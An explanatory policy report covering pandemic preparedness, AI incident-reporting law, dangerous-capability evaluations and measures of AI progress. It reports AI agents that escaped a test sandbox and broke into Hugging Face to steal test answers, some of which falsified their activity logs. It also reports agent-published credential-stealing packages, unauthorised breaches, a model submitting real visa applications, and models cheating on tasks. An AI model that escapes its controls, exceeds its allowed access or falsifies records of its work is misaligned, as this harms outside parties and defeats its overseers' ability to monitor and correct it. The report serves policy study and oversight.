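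The researchers had prepared for MERS, which did not cause the pandemic, but their work also applied to other coronaviruses. Barney Graham, one of the NIH scientists, had argued for deliberately studying a "prototype pathogen" from each virus family that infects people. To use invented figures, if MERS has a 2 per cent chance of causing a pandemic in some period, other coronaviruses together have an 8 per cent chance, and 80 per cent of the benefit carries over to them, then the expected benefit is proportional to 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.084. This is about four times the benefit if the work helped only against MERS.

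This approach falls between preparing for one threat and preparing for everything. It is attractive when the members of a family share a mechanism that researchers can study in advance. AI testers might similarly study how models conceal their actions, since concealment could be part of fraud, sabotage or an escape from the developer's control. But family resemblance can mislead, and the coronavirus case was fortunate because work on the MERS spike would have been much less useful if the pandemic had come from influenza.

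The vaccine's speed had other causes. Moderna used messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein, so the company could switch to a new virus without redesigning its whole production method. The University of Oxford's vaccine used a spike without the two changes and still prevented many cases. Most of the time between the genome's release and the first authorisations in December 2020 went on trials and manufacturing. The MERS work had solved a difficult scientific problem before that process began, but it is hard to say how many months this saved.

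### Sequencing everything in a sample

Scientists had first found the virus with a general-purpose method. A team in Shanghai took lung fluid from a patient in Wuhan and sequenced about 57 million fragments of genetic material, without looking for a particular germ. A computer joined overlapping fragments into a nearly complete genome that resembled those of known bat coronaviruses.

This approach is called pathogen-agnostic, or metagenomic, sequencing. PCR requires testers to know which stretch of DNA to copy, whereas a sequencing machine reads whatever genetic material is in the sample. Most of that material is harmless, which makes a pathogen harder to find. A patient's sample contains mostly human material, and sewage contains enormous numbers of ordinary bacteria and plant viruses.

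A trial published in 2019 tested the method on 204 American hospital patients with suspected infections of the brain or nervous system. Sequencing their spinal fluid found 32 of 58 confirmed infections, including 13 that the hospitals' usual tests had missed. Of the 26 it missed, 11 could be diagnosed only from antibodies and seven only from other tissue, and in eight the fluid contained too little of the germ. Sequencing was a valuable addition to the usual tests, but a hospital relying on it alone would have missed almost half of the infections. A clinical test of this kind can cost a few thousand dollars, so doctors tend to save it for difficult cases.

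Public health teams also sequence sewage, which combines material from many thousands of people. Their chance of detecting a virus depends on how rare it is in the sample and how many genetic fragments the laboratory reads. In 2022 the manufacturer Illumina announced a machine that would cut the cost of sequencing supplies to about $2 per billion letters of DNA. At that price, the supplies needed to read 150 letters from each end of a billion fragments would cost about $600, excluding staff, transport and sample preparation. If one fragment in ten million came from a new virus, the laboratory could expect to read about 100 viral fragments. If the share were one in a billion, it could expect to read one, with a 37 per cent chance of reading none.

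Respiratory viruses can be much rarer in sewage than viruses that infect the gut, so a dangerous one may spread widely before sewage monitoring finds it. Software can spot relatives of known viruses, but genetic material from something unfamiliar may at first look like thousands of other unidentified fragments. Analysts can instead look for sequences that become more common every week. This doesn't require a list of known threats, but it takes time, and analysts still have to find out whether the sequence comes from something harmful.

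At $600 a sample, weekly sequencing at 100 sites would cost about $3.1 million a year in supplies. That is far below BioWatch's budget, although that budget also covers staff, equipment and daily collection. Once sequencing has found a virus, a test tailored to it is usually the cheapest way to track it. By mid-January 2020, a team in Berlin had used the published genome to design a PCR test for COVID-19 that other laboratories could run without sequencing every sample.

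## AI incident laws and the Hugging Face breach of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California and the European Union already required AI developers to report serious incidents, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect in 2027. The breach alarmed many specialists but injured nobody, and lawyers still disagree about whether any of these laws would require a developer to report such an event.

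### Critical safety incidents in three US states

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report every "critical safety incident". The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives four categories:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised copying or alteration of them, results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
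3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition applies only if the model also gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. It therefore covers only a few threat models and sets a high threshold for harm.

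New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same four categories. The table compares their deadlines with those of California and the EU.

| Law | Duty to report begins | Usual deadline | If death or serious injury is imminent |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 24 hours |
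| EU AI Act | August 2025 | "Without undue delay" | No separate deadline |

The state reports can be very short. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a developer must give the date, a plain description and the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Members of the public can also report these incidents in California and Illinois, but the agencies only have to review developers' reports.

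New York first passed a broader definition. Its 2025 list of "safety incidents" included the escape of model weights and critical failures of technical controls, according to the National Law Review, and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, according to PYMNTS. An event counted only if it also provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed that version before it took effect. The replacement brought key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

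Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. A shared definition saves companies work, but any event it excludes is excluded in all three states.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's definition depends on the kind of harm, not on a list of threats. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

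- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives one example of indirect harm, in which a doctor relies on an AI system's mistaken reading of a scan and chooses a treatment that injures the patient. The definition covers this mistake even if legislators did not foresee it, but only once the injury has happened.

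Article 55 requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission could not enforce this duty until August 2026, a month after the breach.

The definition fits these models poorly because legislators wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose and added rules for general-purpose models later. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, "property" here appears to mean physical objects, so a cyberattack that damages only data may not count. The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, does the same and gives companies five days to first report such a breach, but neither document binds the courts.

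### The breach and the outside investigation

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of their usual safety filters and confined them to an isolated environment. The agents left that environment and broke into Hugging Face without being told to, apparently to find the answers to the test.

Some of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public during the incident. Others used a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its agents were responsible.

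OpenAI then allowed two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published their findings in late August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, and some had falsified parts of their activity logs.

### Did the state definition cover the breach?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the facts known in July with the state definition. The first three categories do not apply, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining category, deception, has three elements.

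The first element is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think this is arguable. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may just have been using every available means to complete the task. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The later finding that some agents falsified their logs makes deception much easier to establish.

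The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether agents would deceive the company or attack a real business. Their reading fits the wording better, since the law excludes only tests "designed to elicit this behavior". On KQED's reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost any accident during a test.

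The hardest requirement to satisfy is that the incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that better hacking skills make an AI system more dangerous, but so do most improvements in its abilities. An incident that caused little financial loss is far less severe than one that kills 50 people.

The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three routes to catastrophe listed in the law. However, the law does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. A developer could argue that it already knew its agents had these abilities, so the breach revealed no increase. On that reading, a developer that knew less about its agents would have a stronger duty to report the same event.

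It is also unclear whether the main model was a frontier model. The state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that public data is not enough to determine whether the unreleased model passed that threshold.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer often cannot answer these questions without first investigating, while the purpose of a report is to let the government find out what happened. Uncertainty about each requirement also compounds. If a company's lawyers thought that each of the three elements had an independent 70 per cent chance of applying, the chance that all three applied would be only about 34 per cent.

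#### California's conclusion

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the breach "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood had not yet published the evidence about falsified logs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and did not mention the deception category.

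Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. The incidents listed in SB 1047 included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, which fits the breach well. But an incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made a similar argument about risk.

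### Reports to the EU and other governments

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI, which also published Arnold and Llerena's article, thinks the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, strengthened the case for reporting. The AI Act mainly covers models placed on the EU market, so an incident involving only an unreleased model might fall outside it. If Sol's involvement brings the breach under the Act, a useful report would also have to describe the unreleased model, which did most of the damage.

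Other incidents are in dispute. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. Its agents also breached an Australian government health portal in June, and the company has not said whether it told the AI Office. Legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI treated the incidents differently.

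*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Australian breach before telling the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. The company later apologised for not sharing its early findings sooner. A general inbox is useful for urgent reports only if someone recognises them and forwards them quickly.

According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

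### Anthropic's disclosures and the federal response

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems without permission. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a different kind of accident, which Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed.

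Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months, but most of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A deadline like California's, which starts when the developer discovers an incident, would barely have shortened it. The Institute for Law & AI therefore recommends that developers also be required to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

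The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's disclosures by telling developers to report such incidents at once and repair any damage promptly. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. A day later, the standards agency NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents.

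These practices define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An incident is not primarily a control incident if an attacker directed the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The agencies also define near misses and provide channels for reporting them. Developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to alter, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

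The task force's demand has no clear basis in legislation. Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) found no federal law that generally requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour before it causes concrete harm. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and state laws require notice when certain personal data leaks. A model's alarming behaviour in a test may trigger neither duty.

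### Proposed changes to incident reporting

#### Reporting what would change the government's view

Arnold and Llerena propose basing reporting requirements on how much an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. Good candidates would include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures. Either deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but a developer would not have to prove either one.

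An invented example shows why a harmless event can be informative. Suppose that an agency thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer's containment is weak. Agents escape in 20 per cent of large tests if containment is weak, and in 1 per cent if it is strong. After one escape, the probability that containment is weak becomes

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.69.

The agency thought the containment was probably strong, but after one reported escape it thinks the containment is probably weak. A second escape would raise the probability that it is weak to about 98 per cent, and further escapes would change that little. Arnold and Llerena likewise expect some events to become less important to report as people come to understand them.

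A duty to report surprising behaviour is difficult to enforce, because a developer does not know exactly what the government expects and may say that it foresaw the behaviour. The Institute for Law & AI prefers to base reporting on observable events. It recommends amending SB 53 to cover unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, autonomous cyberattacks and disruption of critical infrastructure, whether or not they cause harm. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, however much computation was used to train them.

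To catch events missing from the list, the Institute would also make developers report anything they consider important to public safety, public health or national security. This avoids punishing a company for failing to guess the government's opinion. But it also leaves a careless company with little to report, because an official would have to show that the company considered an event important.

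#### Power to revise the definition

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, his office described yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology as a way to keep the law responsive (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). However, the law requires the department to review only the definitions of frontier models and their developers, not the definition of a critical safety incident. After the breach, an executive order directed another state agency to recommend a new definition of such incidents that covers loss of control, but legislators would still have to pass it.

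The Institute for Law & AI recommends letting the Office of Emergency Services add categories by regulation, which would let the state change course more easily and quickly. New York has given rulemaking authority to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, so it may be able to ask for more information without a new statute. But an agency with broad authority could make the duty unpredictable, so Arnold and Llerena want legislators to define the scope of this power narrowly.

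#### Near misses and candid reports

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those that occur during training, testing and internal use. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* explains how much information a reporting system loses if it leaves out near misses. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

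Near-miss reporting systems are usually voluntary, but a voluntary system can fail to attract reports. American railways adopted a programme modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system and also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim think AI could have similar trouble because developers compete fiercely and guard technical information, and because the industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

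Developers may also fear reporting candidly. Hoefer notes that an account of what failed and what engineers knew could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps other developers. Wei and Heim find that few systems succeed at both teaching safety lessons and punishing wrongdoing, because the two aims require different designs. They suggest separate systems, in which an agency without enforcement powers, such as NIST, could accept confidential reports while a regulator receives mandatory reports of severe harm. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which protect companies from some penalties if they report early and openly.

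#### Independent investigation

Even if SB 53 had covered the breach, OpenAI could have met its reporting duty with a short description. Arnold and Llerena note that such a report might omit details such as how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the company had seen similar behaviour before, and how long it took to notice. They suggest requiring a simple notice first and a fuller report after the company has dealt with the emergency.

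A company may also restrict an investigation it arranges voluntarily. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to study how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Earlier warnings were central to the NTSB's account of the Potomac collision, but METR and Redwood could not look for similar warnings in the same way.

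GovAI recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends specifying which data developers must keep, making agents easier to trace to their developers, and checking that companies fix the faults investigators find. The Institute for Law & AI proposes letting California compel records and testimony, use outside experts, and require developers to preserve evidence for five years. These powers would be useful against unfamiliar dangers because investigators could decide what to ask after seeing what happened.

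### The case for narrow triggers

Companies can more easily tell what to report when the definition is narrow. People can usually agree that someone has died, but they may argue for months about whether a model was deceptive. Vague rules can also help companies avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that exploited unclear disclosure rules by denying that faults were defects or affected safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same faults it had disputed.

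Precise rules can have loopholes too. Some state data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole then had 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. SB 53 has a similar weakness, because it is precise about deaths and injuries but vague about the dangerous events that precede them. Governments would probably hear about a disaster that killed 50 people even if no law required anyone to report it.

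A better argument for requiring fewer reports is that developers can spend more time fixing problems and officials have less to read. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Only a few companies build frontier models, which limits the burden, but each may run enormous numbers of agents. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If a developer ran a million tasks a week and a model circumvented some control in one of every 1,000, reporting each case would produce 1,000 reports a week.

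The Institute for Law & AI's category for circumventing controls therefore needs some limit. The federal practices count only "significant" actions, though people will dispute what counts as significant. Another solution is to report totals of routine attempts every few months, and to report individually any case in which an agent reaches an outside system. Arnold and Llerena support periodic and aggregated reports for similar reasons. This resembles Gailmard and colleagues' advice to combine a narrow duty with a wider voluntary channel, except that the routine totals would be mandatory.

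The right threshold also depends on the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before deciding on stronger rules, but says California must still ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. A threshold that excludes most warnings makes this harder.

### Tailoring or too high a threshold?

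The Hugging Face breach is weak evidence against tailoring, because California's definition of catastrophic risk already included the right dangers, such as autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. If the law had required developers to report either event regardless of the harm, OpenAI would have had a much clearer duty to report.

Tailoring contributed to the problem in one respect, because legislators let only one kind of event, deception, count before it caused harm. If an agent openly ignored its restrictions and attacked another company, the event might not qualify, even if the agent was as dangerous as a deceptive one.

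The table compares how the existing definitions might apply to four events, the last two of which are invented.

| Event | State definition | EU definition | Federal "control incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | California officials said no | Disputed | Yes |
| A model submits real visa applications during a test | No | Probably not | Probably |
| A teenager dies after a chatbot encourages self-harm | Probably not | Probably | No |
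| A model recommends dangerous doses, but nurses notice every error | No | No | No |

The federal definition has no harm threshold, but it is written for agents that exceed their instructions. The EU definition covers many causes of harm but generally doesn't cover a danger until it has hurt someone. None of the three definitions covers the dosing errors, which are the kind of near miss that the Yellow Card scheme collects for medicines and NASA's reporting system collects for aviation.

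Lowering the threshold in the state laws would cover another breach like the one at Hugging Face, but not the dosing errors, because nobody listed them as a threat. The hospital needs somewhere to report those errors without having to show that the model was deceptive, out of control or capable of causing a catastrophe. California already has a channel for reports from the public, and could start by widening the range of problems that people can report through it.

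## AI evaluations for named dangers and for general ability

Evaluations can find a danger before a developer releases a model, while incident reports come after something has gone wrong. But the designers of evaluations have to decide what to measure. Some tests check for one named danger, such as help with a biological weapon. Others measure general ability, which may give warning of unnamed dangers without showing what they are.

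### From a threat model to a safeguard

Leading developers' safety frameworks consist largely of "if-then" commitments. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer promises to have certain protections in place. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, deals with biological and chemical weapons in five steps:

1. The threat model is a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon.
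2. The dangerous capability is giving that person substantial help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could offer.
3. The tests ask the model for such help, for example with laboratory work that has gone wrong.
4. The model reaches the "High" threshold if OpenAI judges from the results that it could provide this help.
5. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model, and must protect its weights from theft.

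A higher threshold, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous weapon. It requires safeguards during development as well.

Developers use tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about laboratory problems. Expert virologists with Internet access averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, scored about 44 per cent. This suggests that the model could advise a novice, but the test doesn't measure whether the novice could carry out the advice.

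Anthropic came closer to the threat model in a trial for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Participants drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some with only the Internet. Plans written with the model scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for those written without it. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had passed its threshold, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent two months later, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out such dangers.

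The tests did not establish how dangerous the models were, but the companies still acted on the results because they had decided beforehand what to do. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used one automated monitor to pick out conversations about biology and another to check them for dangerous content. A general measure of ability would not have given the company a reason to build either monitor.

### How long the named dangers lasted

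The table shows how three developers changed the dangers in their frameworks.

| Developer | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | April 2025: biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | September 2023: catastrophic misuse, such as help with weapons; early signs of autonomy | October 2024: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research. February 2026: chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research |
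| Google DeepMind | May 2024: autonomy; biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI research | February 2025: other weapons of mass destruction and deceptive models added. September 2025: harmful manipulation added |

Biological weapons have stayed on all three lists. This favours evaluations tailored to named dangers, since virology questions that a laboratory began writing in 2023 would still be useful. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also kept cyberattacks on their lists throughout.

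Concerns about autonomy changed more. In 2023, testers worried mainly about a model that could copy itself to other computers and earn money to keep running. OpenAI's 2025 framework moved self-copying to a list of subjects for further research and gave AI self-improvement its own threshold. By then, Anthropic had also made automated AI research a main concern. A team that knew only how to test for self-copying would have needed different skills within about two years.

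OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework after 16 months. The new version covered only dangers that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It left persuasion to other policies, such as a ban on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, to cover models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A company may therefore remove a danger from its framework because its criteria have changed, even if the danger remains.

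A test may stop being useful even when the category it measures lasts. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a general knowledge test published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent that year, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93 per cent without cheating. Companies have since stopped reporting the results. Likewise, a virology test cannot show which model is more dangerous once every new model gets nearly full marks.

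### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates advanced AI, uses a more general measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays people to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

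P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. β measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

In its original March 2025 study, METR found that *h* had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A revised version in January 2026 had 228 tasks, 31 of which took people at least eight hours. The table gives METR's estimates for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and for two models released in February 2026.

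| Success rate | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.6 hours | 6.5 hours | 12.0 hours |
| 80% | 0.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 1.2 hours |

Time horizons depend heavily on the chosen success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the horizon of GPT-5.2 at 50 per cent, but only about 1.3 times at 80 per cent. Opus 4.6's horizons at these two rates imply that β is about 0.6. On that curve, it would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds or less. METR has too little data to measure reliability that high, but the calculation shows why a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can safely replace a person for 12 hours.

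A LessWrong essay, *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, objects that the measure mixes several abilities. The short tasks tend to be easy, such as searching the web, while the long ones require much more specialised knowledge and problem-solving. A model's horizon may therefore grow because the model has learned more about machine learning, not because it has become better at sustained work.

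General tests also become less informative as models improve. There are only 31 long tasks, so a few successes or failures on them can greatly change the estimate for a model that completes most of the shorter ones. METR has since described the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". Writing harder tasks is expensive because someone has to spend days doing each one to measure how long it takes.

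Another approach is to combine many tests, as the research group Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare old and new models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up that year, though by 40 per cent and in October.

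Neither measure identifies a specific danger, since two models with the same index score may differ greatly in their knowledge of pathogens. General measures are more useful for deciding when to test again, because a sudden rise gives testers a reason to repeat all their specific tests and write new ones.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an even more general measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text and use the result in shared safety standards.

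A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the tokens that actually follow the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its log-perplexity is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

Suppose a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 1 to the three tokens that came next. Its log-perplexity is 0.69, so its perplexity is 2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

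Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He doesn't know what they will be and says "we may not be testing for them today". He therefore proposes shared limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not pass a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as finding a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

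The proposal is an unusually pure general-purpose safeguard, since it would stop development because of dangers that nobody can yet name. It also came with evidence that the pace of progress had changed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on text from the company's own codebase, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.70 to 0.68 would take OpenAI about 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one.

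#### What a single number leaves out

Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, to improve its reasoning and its work as an agent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's figures hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the newer model could do far more. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity), but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

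Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published its loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it, and stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Two of Anthropic's objections, according to Lorica, are that developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could spend a pause finding better ways to train models.

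Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that developers could also game such a limit. A developer could train a very capable model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. The first Z in the test would give it an infinite perplexity, so the model would appear to be far from the limit. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

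Even honest figures may not be comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 130. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1 and 0.65, and the second seems much closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would correct this, provided both companies used the same passage.

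Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, since developers could amend a flawed standard later and the slowdown would be useful in the meantime. They consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a good safety argument. But they want an outside body to apply the limit, with technical auditors who can read the training methods and data, so even a rule based on a single number would depend on skilled staff with access to the company.

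### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had recently received such access at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the development of new models. This speedup has an established threat model, in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can check them, but METR examined whatever evidence it could get instead of relying on a fixed test.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which includes measurements from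 pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computation used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

#### What METR found

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

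METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though it called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computation was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because models do not improve faster by the same factor as staff work faster. For example, an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait days for a computer.

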